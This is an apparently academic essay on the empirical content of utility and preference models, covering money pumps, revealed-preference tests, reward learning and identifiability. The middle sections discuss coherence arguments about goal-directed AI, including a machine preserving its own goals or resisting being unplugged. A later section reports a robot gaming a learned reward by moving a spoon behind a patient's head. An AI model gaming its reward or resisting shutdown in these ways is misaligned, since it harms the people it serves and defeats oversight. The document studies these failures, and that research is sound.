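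Such limits fail for a general reason. If the chooser's own interests determine which outcomes are distinct, they determine both what there is to rank and how to rank it. When an option turns up in two places in someone's ranking, the person will usually have some reason for putting it there, and the same reason will justify counting it as two options. A ban on labels like "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" would achieve little, because Herb can find a reason that doesn't mention the alternative. In one of Filipović's variations, Herb decides that Italian car shares will do worse than German ones because of Italy's subordination to Germany in the Second World War, but he considers this only when he compares Fiat with Volkswagen. If something other than the chooser's interests determines which outcomes are distinct, somebody must decide which reasons are good enough, and no consistency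 requirement can settle that.

### Keeping the options coarse

Filipović proposes that we stop redescribing options. An option, such as a week at home, should be something a person can choose, exchange and end up with regardless of what else is available. Its history can still matter, since a stolen $100 and a gift of $100 are different things to have. But what Maurice turned down is part of his reasoning, not part of his holiday. On this view, Maurice's preferences really are cyclic. Filipović accepts this and concludes that rationality requires transitivity in some domains but not in others.

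The best-known argument for transitivity, the money pump, also works with coarse options. Suppose Maurice holds a ticket for a mountaineering trip. A dealer offers him a trip to Rome in exchange for the ticket and one euro, and he accepts. The dealer then offers him a week at home in exchange for the Rome trip and another euro, and he accepts again. When the dealer offers him the mountaineering trip for a third euro, Maurice thinks refusing would be cowardly, so he pays. He now has his original ticket but is three euros poorer, and the dealer can repeat the same trades.

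Redescribing the options makes Maurice's preferences transitive, but the dealer can still take his money. Once the dealer mentions mountains, the week at home changes from the kind Maurice likes into the kind he dislikes. Broome thinks this is sharp practice, like stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him, so it doesn't show that the victim is irrational. Filipović replies that the dealer knows nothing that Maurice doesn't. If people with transitive preferences over finely described outcomes can still be money-pumped, then avoiding the pump can't be a reason to have such preferences.

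The danger may be small in practice. Filipović cites Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), who reviewed more than a hundred studies of people who violate the axioms and found no evidence of anyone losing money this way. A person can also avoid the pump by taking the first acceptable option and keeping it. If Maurice finds all three holidays acceptable, he will turn down the dealer's first offer.

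Filipović says the proposal is only a sketch. It requires transitivity only within a certain domain, but nobody has yet said where the boundaries of that domain lie. A theorist would have to fix them before seeing the choices. Otherwise, the theorist could declare after every violation that it fell outside the domain, and the requirement would be as empty as before.

Describing options too coarsely can also misrepresent people. If a machine recorded only "big apple", "small apple" and "orange", the polite guest would appear to have no stable taste in fruit. Economists often fix the options in advance as bundles of goods. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that people also care about things outside their own bundle, such as what is left for others and where the choice takes place, so economists' utility functions often get people's values wrong. He considers the economists' answer untenable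 for anyone who wants to know what an agent truly values, but he knows of no good solution.

### A utility function over whole histories

AI researchers ran into the same problem in a dispute about what highly capable machines will be like. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argued that agents who violate the axioms of expected utility theory sometimes act in ways that are plainly bad by their own standards, such as paying a dealer for a series of trades that leaves them with what they started with. He added that whatever process makes a machine very capable should remove any such failures that humans could predict, so the machine should look to us like an expected utility maximiser. Many people who accept this *coherence argument* also think that such machines are dangerous, because one that skilfully pursues even a slightly wrong goal could do great harm.

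Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), replied that every agent is an expected utility maximiser, however it behaves. Let π be any deterministic policy, meaning one that prescribes exactly one action after each possible course of events. Let H be a complete history, a list of everything the agent observes and does from beginning to end. Define a utility function as follows:

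U(H) = 1 if every action in H is the one that π prescribes at that point, and U(H) = 0 otherwise.

The proof that π is optimal takes two lines:

1. U is never greater than 1, so no policy can have an expected utility above 1.
2. An agent that follows π can only produce histories in which every action is the one π prescribes, so its expected utility is exactly 1.

The proof holds for any environment and any beliefs the agent has about it. Shah reaches the same result with a slightly different function, which awards 1 for each step that follows the policy.

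This is the labelling recipe on a larger scale. Each outcome now records everything that has happened to the agent, including every offer it has turned down, rather than only the chosen option's rival. If the agent departed from π at any point, it would have a different history, and we can rank all such histories last without contradicting anything else the agent does.

If a robot's policy is to twitch at every step, U gives 1 to every history in which it only twitches, so the robot is a perfect expected utility maximiser. But U gives it no reason to hoard batteries or fight off someone trying to unplug it. Even backing away from that person isn't a twitch, so every history in which the robot does so scores 0. Under U, the best it can do is keep twitching until the power fails.

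Calling the robot a utility maximiser doesn't help anyone predict it, either, because we need to know everything it will do before we can write the function down. Under such a function, no action can be a mistake. A function built the same way for Lee Sedol's defeat by AlphaGo gives 1 to the game exactly as he played it and 0 to any game in which he found a better move.

### What is left of the coherence argument

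Shah concludes only that the theorems don't show that an intelligent machine must be goal-directed in the way that worries people. It may therefore be possible to build one whose choices fit expected utility theory but which doesn't relentlessly pursue anything. He treats the question of whether people are likely to build goal-directed machines anyway as separate.

He also explains why a substantial theorem constrains behaviour so little. Most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are about gambles. If each policy leads with certainty to one history, the axioms require only that the agent's ranking of histories be transitive, and we can always satisfy that by putting the history we observed at the top. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts the point and also concludes that coherence is compatible with any behaviour.

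Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, asks what happens to this kind of redescription if utility may depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, not on whole histories. His test case, taken from Yudkowsky, is an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If utility covers whole histories, the agent may simply like travelling in a circle. If it covers only states, the agent seems to have spent $150 to return to the state it started in.

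Ngo raises three difficulties for the version with states. No theorem says that an agent must keep the same utility function over time, although he grants that a very capable machine would probably try to preserve its own. A more serious difficulty is that the restriction excludes reasonable goals. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, but there may be no single moment at which the state of the world shows whether they succeeded. A musician may want to play a whole song, and would not be content to play only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. People who care about keeping promises or acting honourably also seem to care about how things come about, not only how they end up.

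The third difficulty is that the traveller never returns to quite the same state, which allows the options to be redescribed again. It is a little older and has new memories. Even if utility depends only on states, a sufficiently fussy agent could value "San Francisco after the trip" more than "San Francisco before the trip". We normally ignore such details, but no coherence theorem requires an agent to do so. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call that inconsistent, although strictly the second offer was of an ice cream plus the memory of having refused one.

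Ngo therefore recommends that people stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk instead about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgement. He later added that he was no longer confident that his two definitions of coherence were useful, though he still stood by the argument overall.

Defenders of the coherence argument think this objection misses the point, because their worry is about agents that pay to travel in circles without valuing the travel itself. Suppose we say in advance that an outcome consists of the city the agent is in and the money it has left, and that more money is better. The agent that ends up in San Francisco $150 poorer could have stayed there and kept the money. No utility function that meets these conditions makes the trip the better choice, so coherence now rules the trip out. Developers often train machines by scoring their results, which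 would tend to eliminate expensive loops. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) makes a related reply, that the arguments describe incentives which push agents and their makers towards coherence.

These replies seem right, but they concede that the theorem alone doesn't give the coherence requirement its content. In the travel example, that content comes from the list of outcomes and the assumption about money. For a machine, we can sometimes justify such a list by pointing to how its developers trained it. This is harder for people, because nobody trained the polite guest on a known score. A learner whose list leaves out manners will classify her choices as incoherent, but one whose list includes everything she turned down could never do so.

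Developers of reward models settle this question, perhaps without noticing, when they choose the network's inputs. A network that gives each answer a single score, regardless of the alternative, cannot fit a rater who prefers answer A to B, B to C and C to A, but a network that takes both answers as input and predicts the rater's choice can.

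## Measuring how much a preference model rules out

A network that scores each answer by itself rules out raters whose preferences run in a circle, but that may not be much. A model that excluded one peculiar pattern of choices and fit all the others would be nearly as uninformative as a model that fits everything. Premise (3), that what fits any choices explains none, is hard to dispute when a model excludes nothing. But most preference models exclude something, and how far the trivialisation worry applies to them depends on how much they exclude. Economists have been measuring this since the 1980s, mostly with shopping records.

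### A shopper who contradicts herself

Suppose Ana spends €10 a week on apples and pears. In the first week, apples cost €1 and pears €2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 pears. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 apples and 2 pears. Each week she buys more of whichever fruit costs more, which is odd but may not look inconsistent.

At the first week's prices, the second week's basket would have cost 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = €8. She could have bought it and spent the remaining €2 on another pear. If her utility rises with each fruit, that larger basket is worth more to her than 4 apples and 2 pears. She turned it down, so the basket she did buy must be worth at least as much. Writing U(2, 4) for the utility of 2 apples and 4 pears:

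U(2, 4) ≥ U(4, 3) > U(4, 2)

In the second week the first basket would also have cost €8, and the €2 left over would have bought another apple:

U(4, 2) ≥ U(3, 4) > U(2, 4)

Together these lines make U(2, 4) greater than itself. No fixed utility function that rises with each fruit fits both purchases.

Ana has broken the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which Crawford and De Rock (2013) set out in *Empirical Revealed Preference*. Basket A is directly revealed preferred to basket B if the shopper bought A when she could have afforded B. A is revealed preferred to B if a chain of such comparisons leads from A to B. GARP requires that if A is revealed preferred to B, then A was not cheaper than B when she bought B. The chains extend Samuelson's weak axiom, which compares only two baskets at a time.

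By Afriat's theorem, a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if it fits some utility function under which every basket can be improved by some small change. Without that condition, some utility function would fit any list, because someone who is indifferent between all baskets might buy anything.

The theorem also gives a way to check a record by arithmetic. For each purchase *t*, we look for a utility level *u*ₜ and a positive number λₜ, roughly the value of an extra euro on that occasion. For any two purchases *s* and *t*, the gain in utility from swapping basket *t* for basket *s* must be no larger than λₜ times the difference in their cost at the prices of occasion *t*. For Ana this means:

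u₂ − u₁ ≤ λ₁ × (8 − 10) = −2λ₁

u₁ − u₂ ≤ λ₂ × (8 − 10) = −2λ₂

Adding the two lines gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible if both λs are positive. Hundreds of purchases produce many more inequalities, but they are all linear, so a computer can easily check whether they have a solution.

If any suitable utility function fits a record, then a concave one does too. Concavity builds in the assumption about trade-offs between goods that Samuelson thought economists had no good reason to believe. A finite record of this kind can never count against that assumption, so the assumption has no explanatory content, at least here.

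GARP is a yes-or-no test, but real shoppers make small mistakes, so economists also measure how serious violations are. To calculate Afriat's efficiency index, they shrink the budgets until the contradictions disappear. If we count a basket as affordable only when it cost less than 80 per cent of what Ana spent, she rejected neither basket when she bought the other, so her index is 0.8. A related measure is the amount a dealer running a money pump could extract from her, which is €2 for each purchase, or €4 of the €20 she spent.

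*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Chen and colleagues gave the same test to the language model GPT-3.5, asking it to divide budgets between two goods in four domains, including food and risky investments. Its average index was above 0.997 in every domain, higher than human subjects scored in comparable experiments. Andrews points out that passing the test shows only that some objective fits the model's choices, and that the objective could be terrible. The study also used few budgets and only two goods at a time, so the test may have been easy to pass.

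### How often random choices pass

A hypothetical shopper has Ana's two budgets and spends all her money each week. She chooses at random, with every split of the money between apples and pears equally likely. This assumes the shop sells fractions of a fruit. She contradicts herself only if she could have afforded each week's basket in the other week.

In the first week she buys between 0 and 10 apples. She could afford the same basket in the second week, when apples are expensive, only if it contains at most 3⅓ apples, which has probability 1/3. The same reasoning applies to pears in the second week, again giving 1/3. Her two choices are independent, so she violates GARP with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. A shopper who chooses at random therefore passes as a rational consumer eight times out of nine.

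In 1987 Stephen Bronars used this idea to measure how demanding a test is. He defined the *power* of a GARP test as the probability that a random shopper facing the same budgets would fail it. Here it is about 11 per cent. Adding budgets usually raises the power, if the budget lines cross. If Ana had had €30 in the second week, she could not have afforded in the first week any basket she might have bought in the second, so no pair of purchases could have been contradictory and the power would have been zero.

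Power also depends on how the irrational shopper is assumed to choose. Suppose she ignores prices and spends between 40 and 60 per cent of her money on each fruit, depending on her mood. She would fail the test only if she spent a third or less on apples in the first week, which she never does, so the test has no power against her. Crawford and De Rock note that some economists now simulate shoppers by drawing from the choices that real consumers made, which is more realistic than using a spinning wheel.

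Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991 to put fit and permissiveness into one score:

score = pass rate − share of possible behaviour that the theory allows

If everyone in a survey with Ana's two budgets passed, the score would be 1 − 8/9, or about 0.11. If only 80 per cent passed, it would be about −0.09, which is worse than random shoppers would do on average. Both models of Ana's journeys to work fit her record, so the weather model scores 1 − 4/32 = 0.875 and the calendar model scores 1 − 32/32 = 0.

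If tastes can change freely between purchases, a theorist can say that Ana loved pears in the first week and apples in the second. Each purchase can then have its own utility function, so every possible record passes. The pass rate and the share of behaviour allowed are both 1, so the score is 0 whatever anybody buys. Labelling each option with its date, as in the previous section, has the same effect.

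Missing data can make a theory just as empty. Crawford and De Rock cite a proof by Varian that if all the prices or all the quantities of one good are missing, the test cannot fail, because some values for the missing data will always make the record consistent. A preference learner has a similar problem if it is allowed to attribute every choice to an unrecorded consideration, such as manners or mood.

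The remedy is to measure beliefs separately from choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues do this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* with language models that make medical diagnoses. They ask a model how probable it thinks each possibility is and what it would decide, then infer how heavily it must weigh different errors to best account for its decisions. Because they have already measured the beliefs, they can't adjust them to improve a poor fit. They find that many models are fairly coherent but are often poor at describing their own priorities or adopting those a user asks for.

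A theory also rules out more when one utility function has to fit more people. It is easy to find a function that fits one shopper's short record, and much harder to find one that fits a thousand shoppers. In 1995, the economist John Gross tested American households for a common utility function and concluded that they did not have one. A reward model that gives each answer a single score relies on the same kind of assumption about its raters, so it rules out more but is also more likely to be wrong.

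### What household records show

Economists have often found that household purchases satisfy GARP or come close. In *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, Beatty and Crawford (2011) asked whether this is a triumph for economic theory or a warning that "almost anything goes". They applied Selten's score to a large panel survey of Spanish consumers covering a broad range of goods.

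Suppose 95 per cent of households pass the test, but 90 per cent of all the ways they could have spent their money would also have passed. The score is then only 0.05. Beatty and Crawford report that taking permissiveness into account can radically change the assessment of how well the theory performs. One reason the test can be so permissive is that household incomes and prices often move in ways that leave few budget lines crossing. The trivialisation worry therefore has some force even against a theory that could in principle be refuted.

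Passing a consistency test in one setting is also weak evidence that someone would pass in another. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) compares people's consistency in risky choices in an experiment with their consistency when buying food in a supermarket. The two were uncorrelated on all four of the study's indices, including Afriat's index and a money-pump measure. If that holds more widely, a designer who finds that a utility function fits someone's choices between gambles can't conclude that one will also fit that person's shopping.

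### Near misses and prospect theory

Selten's score counts only exact fits, which can be misleading. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang) illustrates this with an outcome between 0 and 1 observed in two situations, so that each possible data set is a point in a square. One model allows only points where the outcome is higher in the second situation. Another divides the square into a fine chessboard and allows only the black squares. Each allows half of all possible data, so they are equally demanding by Selten's score. But every point is in or near a black square, so in practice the chessboard model will seem to fit nearly any data.

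Formulas with a few adjustable numbers create the opposite problem. Their predictions form a thin surface within the space of possible data, so the share of possible data they fit exactly is zero, no matter how closely they approximate the rest. Einsiedler (2026) notes in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* that Selten's measure would therefore give all of them the highest possible score for strictness.

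Fudenberg and colleagues measure how far a model misses by. They generate random data sets that meet some minimal conditions, fit the model to each, and compare its average error with that of a simple baseline:

restrictiveness = model's average error on random data / baseline's average error on random data

A model's restrictiveness is 0 if it can fit any data, and 1 if it fits random data no better than the baseline does. A second measure, *completeness*, is the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that the model achieves on real data. A good model should score highly on both, because it then fits what people do and would have fitted little else.

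Their best-known test case is prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice. In this theory, people distort probabilities, typically giving too much weight to small ones, and the value they put on money may rise less than proportionally with the amount. The version tested has three adjustable numbers, one for the value of money and two for the distortion of probabilities. The real data came from 179 people who stated the sure amount they valued as much as each of 25 gambles. The baseline prediction was the gamble's average payout, which is €10 for an even chance of €20 or nothing.

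In the random data, the sure amount had to lie between the two prizes, and a gamble with better prizes or better odds had to be worth more. Fudenberg and colleagues compared prospect theory with disappointment aversion, which holds that people give extra weight to results worse than the sure amount they would have accepted. The version of disappointment aversion they used has two adjustable numbers.

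| Theory | Completeness on real data | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 95% | 0.28 |
| Disappointment aversion | 27% | 0.47 |

Prospect theory's 95 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because the theory also eliminates about 72 per cent of the baseline's error on random data that meet the two conditions. It would have fit fairly well even if people had been quite different, as long as they still preferred better gambles. It does fit the real data better than the random data, so it has captured something about people's choices. Disappointment aversion rules out more behaviour but is mostly wrong about these people.

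Counting the theory's adjustable numbers would not have revealed this, since it has only three. The one that controls the curvature of the probability distortion adds little flexibility but considerably improves the fit to real data. Another, which raises or lowers the whole distortion, adds a lot of flexibility but improves the fit only slightly. Restrictiveness also depends on the kind of gamble. In a 2020 draft of the paper, Fudenberg and colleagues put the theory's restrictiveness at 0.50 for gambles with three possible results.

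Einsiedler argues that these figures understate how much prospect theory rules out, because decades of experiments have narrowed the range of plausible parameter values. She therefore draws values at random from the range that earlier studies support and makes predictions without fitting anything to the new data. On gambles for gains, the models keep different shares of their fitted completeness: 66 per cent for prospect theory, 85 per cent for expected utility theory, and only 3 per cent for disappointment aversion.

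She finds that the formulas alone rule out little conceivable behaviour, but that adding the published parameter values rules out most of the rest. With those values, prospect theory is about as restrictive as disappointment aversion and far more complete.

Premise (2) is about what a model can fit before it has seen any data. A large neural network can fit almost any set of comparisons, so the family of models it could become is close to empty, in that it rules out almost nothing. Once training has fixed the network's weights, it makes a definite prediction about every new pair of answers, and a rater can prove that prediction wrong by choosing the other answer. An AI that pursues a reward model's scores is pursuing the scores of the trained network, which isn't empty just because the family is.

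### Utilities that depend on the whole menu

A Boltzmann model gives every option some chance, but it can still rule out a good deal if the utilities are fixed. Suppose Ana cycles on 60 per cent of mornings and takes the bus on 40 per cent, and then a taxi service opens. She may take the taxi on some mornings, but on the rest the bicycle and the bus must keep their ratio of 3 to 2, because that ratio depends only on the gap between their utilities. If she now takes the bus on 60 per cent of mornings, the bicycle on 30 and the taxi on 10, no fixed utilities fit both periods.

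That content vanishes if an option's utility may depend on what else is on the menu. Write P(x | M) for the probability that Ana picks option x from menu M, and define:

U(x, M) = log P(x | M)

With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula then predicts that she picks x with probability

exp(U(x, M)) / Σ exp(U(y, M)) = P(x | M) / Σ P(y | M) = P(x | M)

where the sum runs over every option y on the menu. The last step holds because the probabilities on one menu add up to 1. Here the bicycle has a utility of log 0.6 = −0.51 before the taxi arrives and log 0.3 = −1.20 afterwards. The recipe reproduces any probabilities, including ones that somebody invented, as long as none of them is zero.

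The recipe still can't predict choices, because we must already know how often Ana picks each option on a menu to write down its utilities. For example, it gives no prediction for a menu with a rickshaw until she has chosen from one. A neural network that takes the whole menu as input uses the same weights for all menus, so fitting it to her choices from some menus also determines its predictions for others.

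Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) tested networks of this kind in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. They collected people's choices on nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles, many times more than any earlier experiment, and trained networks under different restrictions. Some networks had to assign each gamble a value independently, as expected utility theory and prospect theory do, while others could let a gamble's value depend on the other gamble in the pair. The researchers then compared the networks' predictions for pairs not used in training.

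The networks that could process both gambles together predicted better when given enough data. Peterson and colleagues then built a more structured model, which switches between a few ways of valuing money and weighting probabilities depending on the problem. It predicted almost as well as the unrestricted network, and people can understand how it works.

Human choices do seem to be menu-dependent, so a designer who forbids menu dependence to keep a model refutable may end up with a model that contradicts the data. It is probably better to allow menu dependence and require the model to predict choices from new menus correctly.

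### The dispute over Centaur

Binz and colleagues (2025) extended the approach well beyond gambles in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature*. They built a model called Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 participants made more than 10 million choices. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of the training data better than specialised psychological models did. It also still predicted choices well when an experiment's cover story or structure changed.

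Critics soon objected that a model can predict choices without explaining them. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers and colleagues argue that Centaur doesn't arrive at its answers as people do, citing its ability to recall strings of digits far longer than anyone can hold in short-term memory. Xie and Zhu (2025) suspect that Centaur predicts a participant's next choice largely from the earlier ones and makes little use of the task.

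Binz and colleagues used the model to find predictable choices that a simple theory got wrong, and then improved the theory. A model can therefore show how much is left to explain even if nobody fully understands it.

The objection about digits is a good one against treating Centaur as a theory of the mind, but it has little to do with triviality. Centaur has plenty of explanatory content in the sense used here, because it predicts each choice and those predictions could easily have been wrong. Bowers and colleagues want an account of the mechanism, much as Beck did when he insisted that preferences are states that cause choices.

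The shortcut matters more for preference learning. Someone could predict Ana's journeys quite well by assuming that she does today what she did yesterday, since wet days tend to come together. This rule has content and might pass a demanding test, but it doesn't show whether she minds getting wet, so it wouldn't help anyone decide whether to build her a roof.

### Prediction on new data and its limits

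In practice, researchers can answer the trivialisation worry by testing a model on choices it has not seen. They set aside part of a record, fit the model to the rest, and check its predictions against the part they set aside. The calendar model of Ana's journeys fails this test because its rankings for last week's dates imply nothing about next Monday. The weather model predicts that she will cycle if Monday is dry. A model that merely restated the record would not succeed in predicting unseen choices, and this is a strong reason to reject premise (3) as a description of trained reward models.

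Success on held-out data supports the particular rule that emerged from fitting, but gives much less support to the idea that people maximise utility. Einsiedler points out that such testing guards against fitting noise but cannot distinguish a precise theory from a permissive one, because the researcher still uses data to pick the version of the theory that makes the predictions. If Ana had cycled only in the rain, a weather model fitted to that record would also have passed. Fudenberg and colleagues add that this kind of testing tends to favour increasingly flexible models as data sets grow.

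The other limit is more serious for someone building an assistant. Held-out choices normally come from the same source as the training data, but a machine that optimises a learned reward may produce behaviour unlike anything in that data.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* with three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They wrote a true reward for each task and used it to label pairs of robot behaviours, so they knew exactly which preferences the labels reflected. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons and tested the models on new pairs. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

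| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts brought the spoon towards the mouth from in front of the face. Moving the spoon towards the back of the patient's head therefore almost always brought it closer to the mouth, and the reward model learned to reward movement in that direction. The model did very well on the test pairs, but a robot trying to maximize its reward could score even higher by carrying the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

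The robot was doing what the reward model favoured, and poor training was not to blame. The learned reward averaged 277 for the robot trained on it and only 124 for the one that fed the patient properly. In other experiments, Tien and colleagues found that even reward models with more than 99 per cent accuracy on new pairs sometimes led to bad behaviour. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the speeds of the robot's joints in the reaching task, helped a great deal.

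These small simulations from 2022 used labels from a formula instead of people, and they don't show how often chatbots fail in this way. But the mechanism doesn't depend on robots. If good answers in a training set also tend to be long, a reward model can predict raters' choices by counting words, and it will then reward a chatbot for padding its answers.

Restrictive models may be safer in this respect. Fudenberg and colleagues prefer them partly because a very flexible model can learn peculiarities of one data set that do not hold elsewhere. They cite a comparison, using choices between gambles, in which flexible "black box" models transferred less well to new settings than economic models did. But a restrictive model can also be wrong, as disappointment aversion was, and may be unable to represent what a person cares about.

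None of these failures came from an empty model. The feeding robot's reward model implied that a spoon behind the head is better than a spoon in the mouth, which is a definite but false claim. A single comparison of the two would have counted against it, but the recorded attempts contained few or no examples of a spoon behind the head. Tien and colleagues therefore recommend collecting data with wider coverage and asking people for more comparisons as learning proceeds.

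## Reward functions that fit behaviour without explaining it

A wider range of data would have corrected the feeding robot's reward model. In other cases, even unlimited data can't identify the right reward function, because several make the same predictions about everything the data could contain. This gives a second argument for premise (2), that the models can fit any choices, without redescribing the options. How much this problem matters depends mainly on whether the observer knows the person's decision rule.

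### The reward that is zero everywhere

Suppose an observer knows that Ana always does whatever brings her the most reward, and proposes that every action brings her a reward of 0. All her options are then equally good, so whatever she does is the best she could do. The zero reward fits her behaviour whether she cycles to work, takes the bus or stands in the road all morning.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterises all the reward functions for which a policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for rewards that depend only on the state a person arrives in. A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action *a*,

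(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward for each state, and P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action *a*. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state when following the policy from that state. The condition therefore requires the policy to lead to states worth at least as much, on average, as those any other action would lead to. If every reward is 0, the left side is also 0, and the condition holds for any policy in any environment.

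No experiment on a perfect maximiser can rule out that the person is indifferent between all outcomes. Amin and Singh add that a method guaranteed to recognise indifferent people would have to misjudge some people who do care, because an indifferent person might behave exactly as they do. They therefore require a method to succeed only with people who are not indifferent.

The earliest methods got around the problem by choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, since that margin is 0 under the zero reward. Assuming Boltzmann rationality also deals with it. If Ana were Boltzmann-rational and had a zero reward, her choice each morning would be a coin toss, and the chance of fifty tosses all matching the weather is about one in a quadrillion.

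But excluding the zero reward rules out little else. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an observer who knows a maximiser's best action in each situation can reward that action and give 0 to all the others. Ana would get 1 for cycling on dry mornings, 1 for taking the bus on wet ones, and 0 for anything else. This reward function only restates her policy, so it would still predict that she takes the bus in the rain after she had moved to the town with the covered cycle path.

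### Differences that never change the best action

Amin and Singh prove that when rewards depend only on the state, the only changes that leave behaviour the same in every environment are multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, adding a constant to them, or both. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1.

If a reward may also depend on where the person came from, another harmless change is possible, known as potential shaping. We assign any number Φ(s) to each state and define a new reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ by action *a*:

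R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 0.9 and we assign 10 to a café on Ana's route and 0 to everywhere else. She gains 9 on entering the café. If she leaves one step later, she loses 10, which is discounted to 9 at the time she enters. If she stays for ever, she loses 1 at every step, and the discounted losses also add up to 9. The change therefore gives her no reason to visit the café or avoid it, and a machine that learned R′ would act just as well for her as one that learned R.

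### Differences that another environment can reveal

Amin and Singh describe a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest route to a square marked *x*. Only *x* may be rewarding, or a square marked *y* may also be rewarding, though less so, and the agent passes through it whenever it lies on a shortest route. Moving the walls can show which explanation is right. In one rearranged maze, the agent's route shows that it values *y*. In another, it heads for *y* whenever *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4, which shows roughly how the two rewards compare.

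An experimenter who could rearrange the world at will would need few experiments. Amin and Singh's method first finds the best and worst states by making the agent choose between pairs, which halves the candidates each time. It then offers a choice between each remaining state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Ana would be indifferent between the bus and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of arriving dry by bicycle and a 40 per cent chance of arriving soaked. If dry counts as 1 and soaked as 0, the bus must be 0.6, which agrees with her original utilities of 3 for dry, −2 for soaked and 1 for the bus. For a hundred states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 21 experiments would be enough, because each one can test many states at once.

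Amin and Singh consider such an experimenter unrealistic, so they also simulated one who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 for at least one square.

Cao and colleagues study people who make errors. Their agent looks ahead, as Ana does when she mends a puncture on Sunday, and its choices follow the Boltzmann formula, applied to long-run values. They prove that for any policy that gives every action some chance, and for any function *v* that assigns a long-run value to each state, exactly one reward function produces both:

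f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

In this formula λ measures how noisy the choices are, T(*s*′|*s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s*′, and the sum runs over every state *s*′. Since *v* can be anything, an observer can learn nothing about it from the policy. With ten states and two actions in each, the observer has 20 rewards to find, but the policy gives only ten independent numbers because the two probabilities in each state must add up to 1.

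More than one reward function can fit Ana's choices about a puncture. Suppose that on Sundays when she has a flat tyre, she mends it 73 per cent of the time and watches television otherwise. With λ = 1, mending must be worth 1 more than television in the long run. She may find the work 4 worse than television but expect a working bicycle to bring her 5 during the week. Or she may find the work 1 better than television and expect to be no better off on Monday with a working bicycle than without one.

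We could find out which by watching Ana on a Sunday when the bicycle is going to be scrapped the next day. If she dislikes the work, she should mend the tyre only about 2 per cent of the time, but if she enjoys it, she should still mend it 73 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, fixes the rewards up to a constant. They also note that many methods tacitly assume that people ignore the future, and with such a method we would conclude that Ana enjoys mending punctures.

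### Differences that matter when the reward is used elsewhere

Whether an ambiguity is harmful depends on what the machine will do with the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a test. Let *f*(R) be the data that a person with reward function R would generate, and *g*(R) whatever the machine needs to work out, such as the best policy. The data are good enough if, for any two reward functions,

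f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Data are good enough for a task if all the reward functions that fit them equally well lead to the same answer. By this test, most kinds of data are good enough to find the best policy in the environment they came from, but they may not be if the environment changes even slightly.

Suppose Ana lives where every morning has a one-in-five chance of rain. An observer who knows her decision rule and even the exact expected reward of each action learns that cycling is worth 2 on average. Several pairs of rewards would produce that average:

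| Reward for arriving dry | Reward for arriving soaked | Cycling with 20% chance of rain | Cycling with 50% chance of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | −30 | 2 | −10 |

If Ana moves to a place where it rains on half of all mornings, the three rows give very different values for cycling. The bus is worth 1, so she should cycle according to the second row but take the bus according to the other two. We could make cycling there worth any number by choosing the two rewards suitably. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result that wherever the new environment's probabilities differ from the old one's, data of this kind do not constrain an action's expected reward at all. The result depends on letting rewards vary with an action's outcome. If rewards depend only on the situation and the action, this particular ambiguity disappears, but the rewards can no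 longer distinguish arriving dry from arriving soaked.

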